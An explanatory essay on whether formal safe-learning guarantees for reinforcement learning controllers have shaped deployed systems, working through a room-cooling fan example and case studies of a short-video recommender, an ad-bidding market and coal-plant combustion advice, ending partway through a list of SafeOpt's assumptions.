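# Have formal safe-learning guarantees shaped deployed control systems?

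## What a safety guarantee for a learning controller says

A learned controller is a rule for choosing actions in a physical or online system, fitted to data or learned by trial and error rather than written by hand. A safe-learning guarantee is a theorem that such a controller will keep the system within stated limits, always or with a stated probability, if stated assumptions hold. Researchers have worked on such results since the 1990s, often so that machines could learn while in use without breaking things. Whether anyone has used the theorems, or the methods built on them, to run a recommender, a power plant or an aircraft is a historical question, and answering it takes some care because the word "safe" covers several different claims.

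### A fan, a room and a limit of 27 °C

Suppose a fan cools a room full of computers. The room must stay below 27 °C, and a controller sets the fan speed once a minute. The state describes the situation at that minute, here the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the load on the computers. The action is the fan speed, from 0 to 10. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The reward is a number that scores each minute, here the electricity saved compared with running the fan at full speed.

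A Markov decision process combines these into a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the room reached 25 °C doesn't matter. If the walls store heat, the state must also include their temperature for this to hold. Reinforcement learning methods look for a policy with a high total reward without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. They usually try to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes rewards in later minutes count for less.

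The learner finds out what a fan speed does by using it. If the old controller always ran the fan at speed 8 when the room was at 25 °C, its logs don't show what speed 3 would do at that temperature, though speed 3 might cool the room well enough with much less power. Trying speed 3 to find out is called exploration. The simplest method takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. If 5% of actions are random, a controller that acts every minute takes about 72 random actions a day, and on a hot afternoon one of them may switch the fan off when the room is at 26.5 °C. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration methods ignore the risk of an action.

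An action may also lead to damage only later. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues studied the control of gas turbines at Siemens. They called a state "supercritical" if no policy starting from it can guarantee that damage never follows. In their simplified turbine simulation, running at high output sets off a humming in the combustion chamber, and many states that look harmless by their current reward are already supercritical. The fan has such states too. At 26.8 °C with the load climbing, switching to full speed may be too late. So a safe learner has to judge whether an action will make later damage unavoidable, even when it has never tried that action and its model of the room is still incomplete.

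The limit on overheating can be stated as a constraint, separate from the reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei prefer this to subtracting a penalty from the reward for every minute at or above 27 °C, for two reasons. First, nobody can work out in advance how much overheating a given penalty will produce; if it is too small the room overheats, and if it is too large the learner may learn nothing. Second, even a well-chosen penalty shapes the policy at the end of training, not the behaviour during training. The standard model for a separate constraint is the constrained Markov decision process, which has a cost alongside the reward. For the fan, the cost cₜ is 1 in a minute at or above 27 °C and 0 otherwise, and the task is to maximise expected reward while keeping the expected value of Σ γᵗcₜ at or below a limit d.

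### The parts of a theorem

Guarantees use very different mathematics, but each consists of assumptions about the system, a specification of what counts as safe, a conclusion, and the probability that the conclusion holds.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety specification. For the fan, one version limits the expected number of overheated minutes, say to ten a day. Another limits the probability of reaching 27 °C at any point in the day. The strictest versions require the temperature limit to hold at every step with probability 1. A policy that keeps the room cool on 99 days and lets it overheat for 500 minutes on the hundredth averages five overheated minutes a day, so it meets the ten-minute limit but fails the strictest versions. The probability of any violation is never larger than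 the expected number of violations, so keeping the expected number of overheated minutes per day to 0.01 also keeps the daily chance of overheating to at most 1%.

A recent theorem shows all the parts at work. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove that their algorithm respects a cost budget throughout learning, on four assumptions. Put in terms of the fan, these are:

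- Random disturbances to the temperature are independent from minute to minute and follow a normal distribution with a fixed variance.
- A small change in temperature or fan speed changes the next temperature, the reward and the cost by at most a known multiple of that change (Lipschitz continuity with known constants).
- The unknown physics of the room belong to a particular class of smooth functions, and the owner knows a number B that bounds their complexity.
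- The owner already has a cautious policy that meets the limit under every model of the room compatible with prior knowledge.

The proof also assumes that the learned model is well calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the system's true dynamics lie within the model's error bars everywhere.

Each minute, the algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the proposed action is taken and the cautious policy runs from then on. If the sum is below the budget d, the proposed action goes through. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over as a fallback controller. The pessimistic estimate includes an extra term for the model's uncertainty, so unfamiliar fan speeds get high cost estimates until data shrink that term. The guarantee is that, with probability 1 − δ, every training episode satisfies the constraint.

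This is a strong result, but the budget applies to expected cost, so a single day above 27 °C does not contradict the theorem. The last assumption requires the owner to start with a safe controller, and the theorem shows that the owner can then learn a better one within the budget. Fan data sheets do not list B. In their experiments, which include real hardware, Wendl and colleagues model the dynamics with neural networks and point to empirical correction for calibration, so whether the proof applies to the running code depends partly on testing.

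The probability needs the same scrutiny, especially the period it covers. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction to one way of blocking unsafe actions, explains that an event with a tiny probability at each step becomes certain over unlimited time, so probabilistic guarantees often cover a fixed number of steps. If the fan has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure each minute, the chance of at least one failure is about 41% over a year and above 99% over ten years.

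People usually misuse a theorem by applying it where its assumptions don't hold. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of results that hold with high probability, calls this the main ethical risk of the whole literature and recommends explicit checklists. Other causes of harm are outside the scope of any theorem about a controller. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) re-examines self-driving accidents in which US investigators emphasized missing safety measures and, in one case, the company's "inadequate safety culture".

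### What the conclusion may cover

A limit on average cost is the weakest common form of safety guarantee and the easiest to pursue. Constrained policy optimisation, a well-known 2017 algorithm, aims for such a limit. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) class most methods of this kind as "soft constraints". The learner may break the limit during training, especially early on, and usually becomes safer, but without a formal guarantee. In exchange, these methods need no model of the environment. The researchers consider them suitable where an unsafe action does no major damage.

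Safe exploration, in the strict sense, means staying safe at every step of training. Here the fan must never let the room pass 27 °C, even on the first day. Krasowski and colleagues explain that this hard guarantee is available only if the owner has a model that covers everything the real room might do and errs only on the side of caution. One way to obtain the guarantee is a run-time filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a violation.

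A guarantee of safety at every step of operation need not cover training. Engineers can train the fan controller in a simulator, where overheating harms nobody, then freeze the policy and verify it before installation. The owner has to redo the proof whenever somebody retrains the policy or the room changes.

Improvement over an existing policy is different again, and here "safe" has little to do with physical danger. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy with expected return below a chosen baseline is at most δ. Their method is a form of offline training, which means learning from recorded data without experiments on the live system. It reweights each recorded sequence by how much more, or less, likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions:

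estimated return = R(τ) × ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to pick a candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower bound on its performance. If the bound exceeds the baseline's performance, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The strict version of the bound needs a great deal of data. Two other versions need less, but they rely on simplifying assumptions that Thomas and colleagues describe as typically false, and they label the results "semi-safe". *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extends a related method that copies the old policy wherever data are scarce.

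For the fan, with reward measured in electricity, such a guarantee would mean that the new policy probably saves at least as much power on average as the old one. It would not cover the 27 °C limit. The guarantee also weakens with each round of policy improvement. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects the bound on the chance of error over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after twenty rounds and so gives no assurance, though Thomas adds that the actual chance of error may be lower.

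### Where the hope came from

In early work in the 1990s, researchers asked what a learner should optimise if unlucky outcomes matter. A 1994 example by Matthias Heger, reproduced by García and Fernández, compares two policies. One has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but a worst case of 44 + 2γ. The other has an expected return and a worst case of 310 + 2γ. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the first because its expected return is one unit higher.

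The mathematics of constraints came from telecommunications. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) considers a controller with several objectives, such as low delay, low loss and high throughput, and minimises one cost under limits on the others. For problems with finitely many states, Altman turns the search for a policy into a linear program whose variables are the shares of time that the system spends in each combination of state and action. This works because expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of those shares. His survey chapter *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes the intended uses, such as deciding which calls to admit to a network that carries voice, video and data with different bounds on delay and loss. As Ray and colleagues note, this work does not show how a learner can stay within the limits while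 the transition probabilities are still unknown.

Hans and colleagues addressed that gap in 2008. They combined a function that estimates how safe an action is with a backup policy that leads the plant out of critical states, and wrote that with both, safe exploration was "basically solved". In their turbine simulation, the method explored without taking a damaging step, and the best policy derived from its data matched the theoretical optimum. They ended the paper by saying they aimed to apply the method to a real plant.

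The topic reached a wider public through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that lists safe exploration among its problems and calls it arguably the most studied of them. The agenda acknowledges that projects can often simply hard-code the avoidance of catastrophe, as when a robot helicopter overrides its learned policy near the ground. It predicts that this will fail as systems grow more autonomous, because nobody could list every way such a system could wreck a power grid. In 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robots and obstacle courses for comparing constrained learning algorithms, and said it hoped such measurements might one day feed into government standards. The accompanying paper by Ray and colleagues predicted that the difficulty of building good simulators would push training into the real world.

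If hand-written overrides keep working, or if training stays in simulators and recorded data, few operators will need a theorem about safe exploration on live equipment. The available methods have also been limited. As late as January 2026, Wendl and colleagues wrote that methods with guarantees often struggle to scale to complex tasks, while methods that scale typically fail to ensure safety during learning.

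### How to tell whether anyone used it

Adoption comes in degrees, and the fan serves to mark them off.

| Degree of adoption | What the installed system has | The fan |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee in force | The method, plus a check by its owners that the theorem's assumptions hold for this system | The owners have measured the disturbances, justified B and tested the cautious policy in this room |
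| Method without its guarantee | The algorithm, with assumptions that fail or that nobody has checked | The same code runs, with a value of B that somebody guessed |
| Design influence | An idea or structure from the theory, but neither the algorithm nor the proof | An ordinary learned controller, plus a cautious fallback that its designers took from the safe-learning literature |
| None | Nothing traceable to the theory | A thermostat |

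Design influence is the hardest of these to establish. Engineers built overrides and cut-outs long before anyone proved theorems about learning, so a deployed system's resemblance to the theory is not enough to show influence. A citation, a shared author or a statement by the designers is much stronger evidence.

A trial on live equipment also differs from lasting operation. In a trial, researchers choose the week, watch the readings and can quickly switch the controller off. Over a longer period, the weather gets hotter, sensors drift, new computers are installed in the room, and the system is run by staff who never worked with the researchers. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes deployment as a cycle in which significant changes in the environment may force engineers to redesign the algorithm and deploy it again. The guarantee's assumptions need to be checked again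 in each round, because a successful week shows only that they held that week.

Company systems are only partly documented. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on marketing data from a Fortune 20 company that they do not name. Siemens followed up the turbine research with a patent, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*. The patent allows for use "both in the real operation and during simulation", so it does not establish whether any turbine ever ran the method. A firm may use a method and have no reason to publish that, so a lack of evidence for adoption is only weak evidence against it. It is stronger evidence when a company has described its safeguards at length without mentioning a theorem.

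## Limits on average cost in recommenders, advertising and power plants

To set a limit on expected cost, a system's owner needs little more than a way to score violations. Companies have deployed learning methods built around such limits in a video app, an advertising market and coal-fired power stations.

### Putting a price on violations

Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π, and J_C(π) its expected discounted cost, which a constrained Markov decision process keeps at or below d. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. A video app has too many states and too many unknown probabilities for Altman's linear program, so learning methods usually fold the constraint into the objective by means of a Lagrangian:

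L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ acts as a price per unit of cost. If the price is too low, the best policy breaks the limit. If it is too high, the policy gives up reward for nothing. The algorithm therefore adjusts the price as it learns:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost J_C(π).
2. Change the price to max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)), where η is a small step size.
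3. Improve the policy for a while, counting each unit of cost as a loss of λ units of reward.
4. Go back to step 1.

In the fan example, suppose the limit is ten overheated minutes a day, with no discounting, a starting price of zero and η = 0.05. If the first policy overheats the room for 30 minutes a day, the price rises to 0.05 × 20 = 1, so each overheated minute now cancels one unit of saved electricity. The next policy overheats the room for 16 minutes, and the price rises to 1.3. The one after that overheats it for 8 minutes, and the price falls to 1.2. If all goes well, the price settles where the average cost meets the limit.

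This spares the owner from guessing a penalty in advance, when a bad guess can ruin the result. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot broke the safety limit by a wide margin, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

The weakness of the multiplier method is that the multiplier rises only after the policy has broken the limit. Achiam and colleagues point out that only the policy at the end of training is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and the cost rose too fast for the multiplier to keep up. In a simpler task, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the robot within the limit but could greatly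 reduce its reward. Even the guarantee for the final policy depends on the learning process converging, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside problems small enough to write out as a table.

A policy that meets the limit may still be unacceptable, like the fan policy whose overheating all occurs on one day in a hundred. Discounting loosens the limit further by giving later violations less weight. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of one at the start, so about 150 violations that late count as much as one at the start.

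Whether a limit on average cost is enough depends on the system. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), Su, Wu and colleagues accept such limits for tasks like scheduling loads or planning storage, where a brief excess does little harm. But most limits in a power grid must hold at every instant, and they warn that Lagrangian methods do not guarantee this. In one of their examples, a voltage controller's cost is the total amount by which voltages fall outside ±5% of their nominal values. Training reduces the total, but any single voltage may still go out of range.

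### A bound on the next policy

Achiam and colleagues wanted the constraint to hold during training too. They started from the problem that the learner must use data from its current policy π to estimate the cost of a new policy π′ that it has never run.

They estimate this cost from the cost advantage, A_C(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s and then returning to the old policy. Averaging the advantage of the new policy's actions over the states the old policy visits gives a fair estimate if the two policies are similar, but the estimate becomes inaccurate when the new policy leads to different states. For example, if a new fan policy runs slower at 25 °C, the room will spend more time at 26 °C, a temperature for which the old logs may contain little data. Achiam and colleagues prove that the error is at most a multiple of the average difference between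 the two policies' action probabilities.

An algorithm could add this worst-case error to the estimate and demand that the sum stay below d. Every policy during training would then satisfy the constraint, provided the first one did. Achiam and colleagues write down exactly this update and then set it aside, because for discount factors near 1 the correction is so large that the learner could take only tiny steps. Their practical algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, leaves the correction out of the constraint. It limits the size of each step instead, by capping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, at a number δ. The next policy may then exceed the limit, but only by a bounded amount:

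J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign.

With ordinary values of δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the square root is 0.141, the denominator is 0.0001, and the permitted excess is about 1,400. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so the bound permits an excess fourteen times the largest possible cost. With a shorter horizon (γ = 0.9), the permitted excess falls to 12.7, which is still more than the largest possible cost of 10.

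Anyone deciding whether to release a controller needs an upper limit on cost that is below what they can tolerate. A limit of 1,400 doesn't help, because even a controller that breaks the rules at every step stays within it. With ε held at 1, reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.000000005, two million times smaller. ε also shrinks as the updates get smaller, so δ would not have to fall that far. But ε is a maximum over all states, including those the system has never visited, so the owner cannot calculate it from the logs.

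The implementation also departs from the theorem. Constrained policy optimisation replaces the exact problem with a linear approximation and estimates its terms from samples, so it sometimes exceeds the cost limit and must then take a recovery step that only lowers the cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which proposes a rival algorithm, says recovery is often difficult and may not always work well in practice. Achiam and colleagues had added a safety margin to allow for violations. They trained a second model to predict the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, and constrained the sum of the actual cost and this prediction.

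In their experiments, the algorithm kept the cost close to the limit much more steadily than the multiplier method did. This is good evidence for the design, but all of it comes from simulation. A simulated point, four-legged robot and humanoid ran in circles, and the point and the four-legged robot also collected apples while avoiding bombs. Siemens was among the funders, but the paper contains no industrial test. Researchers still build on the algorithm, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). The commercial systems described below used other methods.

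### Short videos and advertising bids

Kuaishou runs one of China's large short-video apps. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), most of them Kuaishou employees, describe its recommender in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*. The state covers the user's history and the candidate videos, and the action is a list of predicted preferences that the system uses to rank the videos. The reward is watch time. The constraints are lower limits on other responses, such as likes, shares and comments.

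The team found that the standard Lagrangian approach worked poorly here. Every video produces some watch time, but a user may go through dozens without sharing one, so watch time outweighs shares in a combined reward. Searching for good values of several multipliers also took too long, because each trial required another training run.

Their alternative has two stages. They first train a policy π₂ purely to increase interactions. Then they train the main policy for watch time while keeping it close to π₂. With one such side policy, as in the live test, the target is

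π*(a|s) ∝ π₂(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/λ)

where A(s, a) is the advantage of an action in watch time. The formula starts from the actions that the interaction policy favours and shifts weight towards those that hold attention longer. An action's weight doubles when its advantage is about 0.7λ, so a small λ allows a large shift.

For the live test, the company randomly split users into groups, trained each method for a couple of days, then froze the policies and compared them with the existing ranking model for one day.

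| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time and interactions in one weighted reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only (stage one) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

Kuaishou then launched the two-stage method in full. Cai and colleagues write that a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions is statistically significant on this platform. By that standard, the gains in watch time and shares are significant, but the fall in comments, which they attribute to a natural trade-off with watch time, is not.

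This is a real deployment of a method from the theory of constrained decision processes, but it is less clear how much of that theory it kept. In production, engineers set every λ to the same value for practical reasons, and no update raises λ when a response falls below its limit. The limits appear in the problem statement, but the algorithm doesn't use them. The paper's one theorem gives the formula for the target policy and does not cover whether the constraints hold. The best grade is therefore design influence. "Method without its guarantee" is arguable because the published algorithm does run in production, but it fits less well because that algorithm never had a safety guarantee.

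Alibaba's work on advertising has a much stronger claim to have shaped a deployed system. On its shopping site Taobao, software bids on behalf of advertisers in a continuous stream of auctions for advertising space. Each advertiser sets a budget, and the software tries to win as much valuable space as possible within it. Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022) model this as a constrained Markov decision process in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*. Enforcing the budget itself needs no sophisticated method, because in the usual training set-up the episode ends when the money runs out.

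Companies thought it too risky for bidding policies to learn by exploring on the live market, so they had trained them in simulators built from old auction records. Those simulators left out the first stage of the auction, which cuts about a million advertisers to about a hundred, and held market prices constant regardless of how other advertisers might respond. The team compared ten policies in the simulator and in live tests. The policy that ranked first in the simulator came ninth on the live market, with a loss of 2.5%, and the best live performer, at +4.4%, had ranked seventh in the simulator. Across all ten policies, the correlation between the two rankings was roughly −0.5. A very low simulator score did indicate a bad policy, but the simulator could not identify the best of the policies that scored well.

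So the team explored on the live market, under a rule with a proof. In their definition, exploration is safe if the expected value won over the day falls no more than a set amount below that of the policy already in use. They chose 5%. No single bid is unsafe in this sense, because sensible bidding later in the day can make up for one odd price. The exploring policy follows the existing one except during a window of ΔT steps starting at step t₁, in which it may move each bid up or down by at most ξ. The theorem bounds the loss:

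|V(exploring) − V(existing)| ≤ ξ · γ^t₁ · L · ΔT

L is an upper limit on how fast the day's total can change as one bid changes. Given L, the team can solve for the largest ξ that keeps the loss below 5%.

The guarantee then depends on L, which Mou and colleagues calculate from four constants. Two of them cap the number of auctions won at a given bid, and the other two cap how much a small change in budget can affect the day's total. Mou and colleagues argue that these assumptions are plausible because the market would be unstable if a slightly higher bid won vastly more auctions. They also include a chart of data from their own simulator. Their settings for the live trial include a value of 0.1 for ξ but no values for the four constants.

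The proof also has gaps. The stated assumption is that the number of wins stays below a multiple of the bid, but the proof requires the stronger condition that a small rise in the bid brings only a few extra wins. A count of wins goes up in jumps, so it cannot meet that condition exactly, though it may come close with many auctions at many different prices. Another step uses a first-order approximation without bounding its error.

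The trial ran from 28 April to 26 May 2022 and involved thousands of real advertisers. In a test on 1,300 of them, exploration reduced the value won by 1.83%, well within the 5% allowance. Random variation around the existing bids reduced it by 3.32%. Policies trained on the new data beat the company's earlier learned bidder by 3.2% at first and by 3.75% after three more rounds. These figures are averages over many advertisers, while the theorem applies to each advertiser separately, so a few may have lost more than 5%.

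By the adoption test, this is a method used without its guarantee, in a four-week trial. Still, theory and practice were unusually close. A company let a learner explore on a live market under a rule taken from a safety theorem, and measured the quantity that the theorem bounds. The claim of safety rests on that measurement, because nobody established L for the real market. *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding* (2024), a later paper part-funded by Alibaba, proposes another method of safe exploration. This suggests that the company remained interested, but does not show that either method went into permanent use.

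### Advice for coal-plant operators

DeepThermal, a system for improving combustion in coal-fired power stations, brought the multiplier update itself into heavy industry. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system was installed at four Chinese plants. A coal-fired generating unit has 70 to 100 important settings, such as valve positions and air flows, and hundreds of sensors. The reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2. The costs are violations of limits on load, internal pressure and temperature.

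The team trained the learner offline on one to two years of operating records, because nobody would let it experiment on a boiler. They also trained a neural network to simulate the plant, and protected the learner from the simulator's mistakes in two ways. They discarded a prediction if a small disturbance to the inputs changed it a lot. If a predicted situation looked unlike anything in the records, they kept it but reduced its reward.

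DeepThermal then raises or lowers λ by the rule in step 2 above. Step 1 requires running the policy and measuring its cost, but DeepThermal uses a second network to estimate the cost from records and simulated data. If that network underestimates the cost of an unfamiliar setting, λ stays low and nothing in training corrects the error. The records probably make this worse, because a well-run plant seldom breaks its limits and so provides few examples of violations. Zhan and colleagues train two estimates of the reward and use the lower one to avoid optimism, but they do not take the same precaution with cost, where the higher estimate would be the safer choice.

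The system also adds up all the costs, using weights chosen by experts, and applies a single limit to the total. A policy can therefore offset a breach of the pressure limit by staying further inside the temperature limit, although plant engineers do not normally treat the two as interchangeable.

DeepThermal recommends settings, and a human operator makes the changes. A screen in the control room shows each setting's current value with the recommended value beneath it, and uses red or yellow if the two differ by much. The plant's existing control system stays in place. Tests lasted between one and two hours. The largest gain the team reports was at the Langfang station on 18 July 2020, when combustion efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%. The team estimates that a gain of half a percentage point in a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

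That estimate holds only if the gain lasts. The tests compare each unit with its own state an hour earlier, with no second unit as a control, and the headline figures are the highest values reached during the test. Zhan and colleagues state that all four plants operated safely and that the system passed the customers' acceptance checks. Their one numerical test of the cost limit uses a simulated running robot with a cap on the force in its joints.

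DeepThermal is the clearest case here of a method deployed without its guarantee. It uses the textbook algorithm and was installed for regular use, with retraining planned every few months. However, the algorithm's assumptions fail or remain unchecked, and its output reaches the boiler only through a trained operator. Few similar deployments have followed. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) still describes real-world use of reinforcement learning in power generation and chemical processing as rare because of strict safety and stability requirements. Su and colleagues find that training on real energy systems happens mainly where little can go wrong, such as in managing the energy use of buildings.

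### Certificates from recorded data

Statisticians have developed ways to use data on past results to show that a new policy is probably no worse than the old one. These guarantees don't depend on the physics of a boiler or the smoothness of a market.

The simplest setting is a bandit problem, a repeated choice in which one action does not affect the situation in the next round, such as choosing one of five banners to show on a web page. A conservative bandit algorithm tries new banners while keeping its total reward, at every point and with high probability, above a fixed share of what the usual banner would have earned. It builds up a reserve by showing the usual banner. If the share is 95%, a hundred rounds with that banner allow five rounds that might earn nothing. Alibaba's 5% allowance has the same form, but its proof relies on the smoothness of the auction rather than a running count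 of rewards.

Off-policy evaluation, the relevant tool for decisions with longer-term consequences, uses an old policy's logs to estimate how well a new one would do. Thomas and colleagues' method does this by reweighting recorded sequences. It multiplies the weights of the individual actions, so long sequences can get extreme weights. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to choose each recorded action, a sequence of 50 actions gets a weight of about 9,100. If it is 0.8 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00001. A handful of sequences can then determine the estimate, and a valid lower bound becomes too low to be useful.

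Cai and colleagues at Kuaishou note that the full product of ratios gives an unbiased result whose variance can be huge, so in training they use only the ratio for the current action. When they score policies on recorded data, they also cap each ratio at a constant and divide by the sum of the weights. This makes the scores much steadier but also biased, possibly in the new policy's favour. Engineers can therefore use the scores to choose what to test next, but not as a certificate.

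The logs may be unsuitable in other ways. Reweighting needs the probability that the old policy chose each action, and DeepThermal's records come from human operators, for whom no such probabilities exist. Rawat adds the conditions for any causal interpretation, which essentially require the records to include everything that influenced both the action and the result. If an operator closes a valve because of an odd noise, the records fail this requirement unless they include the noise.

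Seldonian algorithms extend this idea by letting the user define a measure of unwanted behaviour and set the largest acceptable probability of it. The unwanted behaviour could be, for example, a model making many more errors for one group of people than for another. As in Thomas and colleagues' method, the algorithm returns a solution only if it passes a test on data set aside beforehand.

None of the teams at Kuaishou, Alibaba or the coal plants describes using a certificate of this kind to approve a release. Mou and colleagues considered a related method, in which a new policy may explore only after passing a test on recorded data. They rejected it because auto-bidding has no reliable offline test, and their ten misranked policies support this. Three systems are too few to settle how widely industry uses such certificates. They do show that, at least in advertising, the main obstacle was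 that recorded data predicted the live market poorly, a problem that refining the confidence bound would not fix.

### What a live test can and cannot catch

Online platforms can try a new policy on some of their users. In an A/B test, the company assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the results. In a staged release, it might start with 1% of users, then expand to 10% and finally to everyone. Engineers watch guardrail metrics, such as crashes or complaints, and return to the old version if any of these gets worse. Cai and colleagues divided their users this way, and Mou and colleagues tested policies on groups of 1,300 to 1,600 advertisers.

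Random assignment also gives a statistical guarantee, with far weaker assumptions than any theorem in this section. The company doesn't need to know L or ε, or to have a model of the user. The test also applies to the policy that will actually run. Mou and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times with different random starting values and tested each resulting policy. Nine beat the earlier bidder, by up to 3.01%, and one did 0.53% worse. The live test identified the worse policy, which a theorem about the algorithm would not have done because it would have applied equally to all ten.

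If a policy is bad, some users or advertisers receive it while the A/B test runs. This is tolerable when the damage is a slightly worse set of videos for a day, or a few per cent of an advertising budget, and when engineers can switch back at once. A boiler explosion would not be tolerable, which is one reason DeepThermal uses an operator instead of an A/B test.

Live tests can also miss rare harms. If 1,300 advertisers take part and none suffers a serious loss, the true rate of such losses could still be as high as 1 in 430, at 95% confidence. A one-day comparison cannot detect an effect that takes months to appear. Advertisers using the new policy bid against those using the old one, so part of the measured gain may come from the other group's losses and disappear once everyone uses the new policy.

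Guardrails and constraints protect only what someone has chosen to measure. At Alibaba they covered the advertiser's budget and the value won with it. At Kuaishou they covered shares, downloads and comments, all of which the company wants to increase for its own reasons. A user who stays up until three in the morning watching and sharing videos satisfies every constraint in Kuaishou's system and raises its reward. Kuaishou's public research data also include a "hate" response, which is closer to a complaint and which users gave to about one video in 2,000. In those data, the two-stage method would have reduced "hate" responses by 19% compared with imitating the existing recommender, while the single weighted reward would have increased them by 28%. The published results of the live test do not include these responses.

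## Exploring outward from settings known to be safe

Engineers can't rely on A/B tests when a single bad trial could crash a drone, shut down a particle accelerator or hurt a patient. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for such cases that starts from a setting known to be safe and works outward.

SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for tuning a few numerical settings when each test takes a lot of time or money. An engineer runs the machine with fixed settings and records the result. The algorithm then proposes settings for the next run, rather than choosing an action every minute.

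### How the safe region grows

Suppose an ordinary controller runs the fan and has one adjustable number, the minimum fan speed x. The safety measure f(x) is 27 minus the highest temperature that the room reaches on a standard test day, so it must stay at or above a threshold h = 0. Nobody knows f in advance, but the owner knows that x = 6 is safe. Each round then has four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. This statistical model assumes that nearby settings give similar results. For every setting it supplies an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near tested settings and large far from them.
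2. Compute a lower confidence bound, l(x) = μ(x) − √β · σ(x), and an upper bound u(x) with a plus sign instead. The constant β determines how cautious the bounds are.
3. Enlarge the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some setting x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h, where L is a limit on how steeply f can change.
4. Within the safe set, pick out the settings that might turn out to be the best and those whose test might let the set grow. Test whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds, and go back to step 1.

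Suppose the lower bound at speed 6 is 2.0, so the room very probably peaks at 25 °C or less. With L = 4, changing the speed by 0.5 can raise the peak by at most 2 degrees, so all speeds within 0.5 of 6 count as safe. The algorithm might test 5.5 next. If the lower bound there is 1.2, the safe set extends by another 0.3, to 5.2. The steps get shorter as the algorithm nears the limit.

If f can really change by 8 degrees per unit of speed, only speeds within 0.25 of 6 are certain to be safe. The algorithm would have approved a test at 5.5, where the room could reach 29 °C. Overestimating L is safe but slows exploration, since L = 16 allows steps of only 0.125 from the same starting point.

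SafeOpt also can't find a better setting that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, so Sui and colleagues promise only that it will find the best setting it can reach safely.

### The theorem and its constants

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tests satisfies f(x) ≥ h, and that after a finite number of tests it finds a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best reachable one. They assume the following:

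- The owner starts with at least one setting, and every starting setting is safe.
- The slope of f never exceeds a known constant L.
- The measurement noise averages zero, whatever happened in earlier tests, and never exceeds a known size.
- A known number B is at least as large as the squared norm of f.

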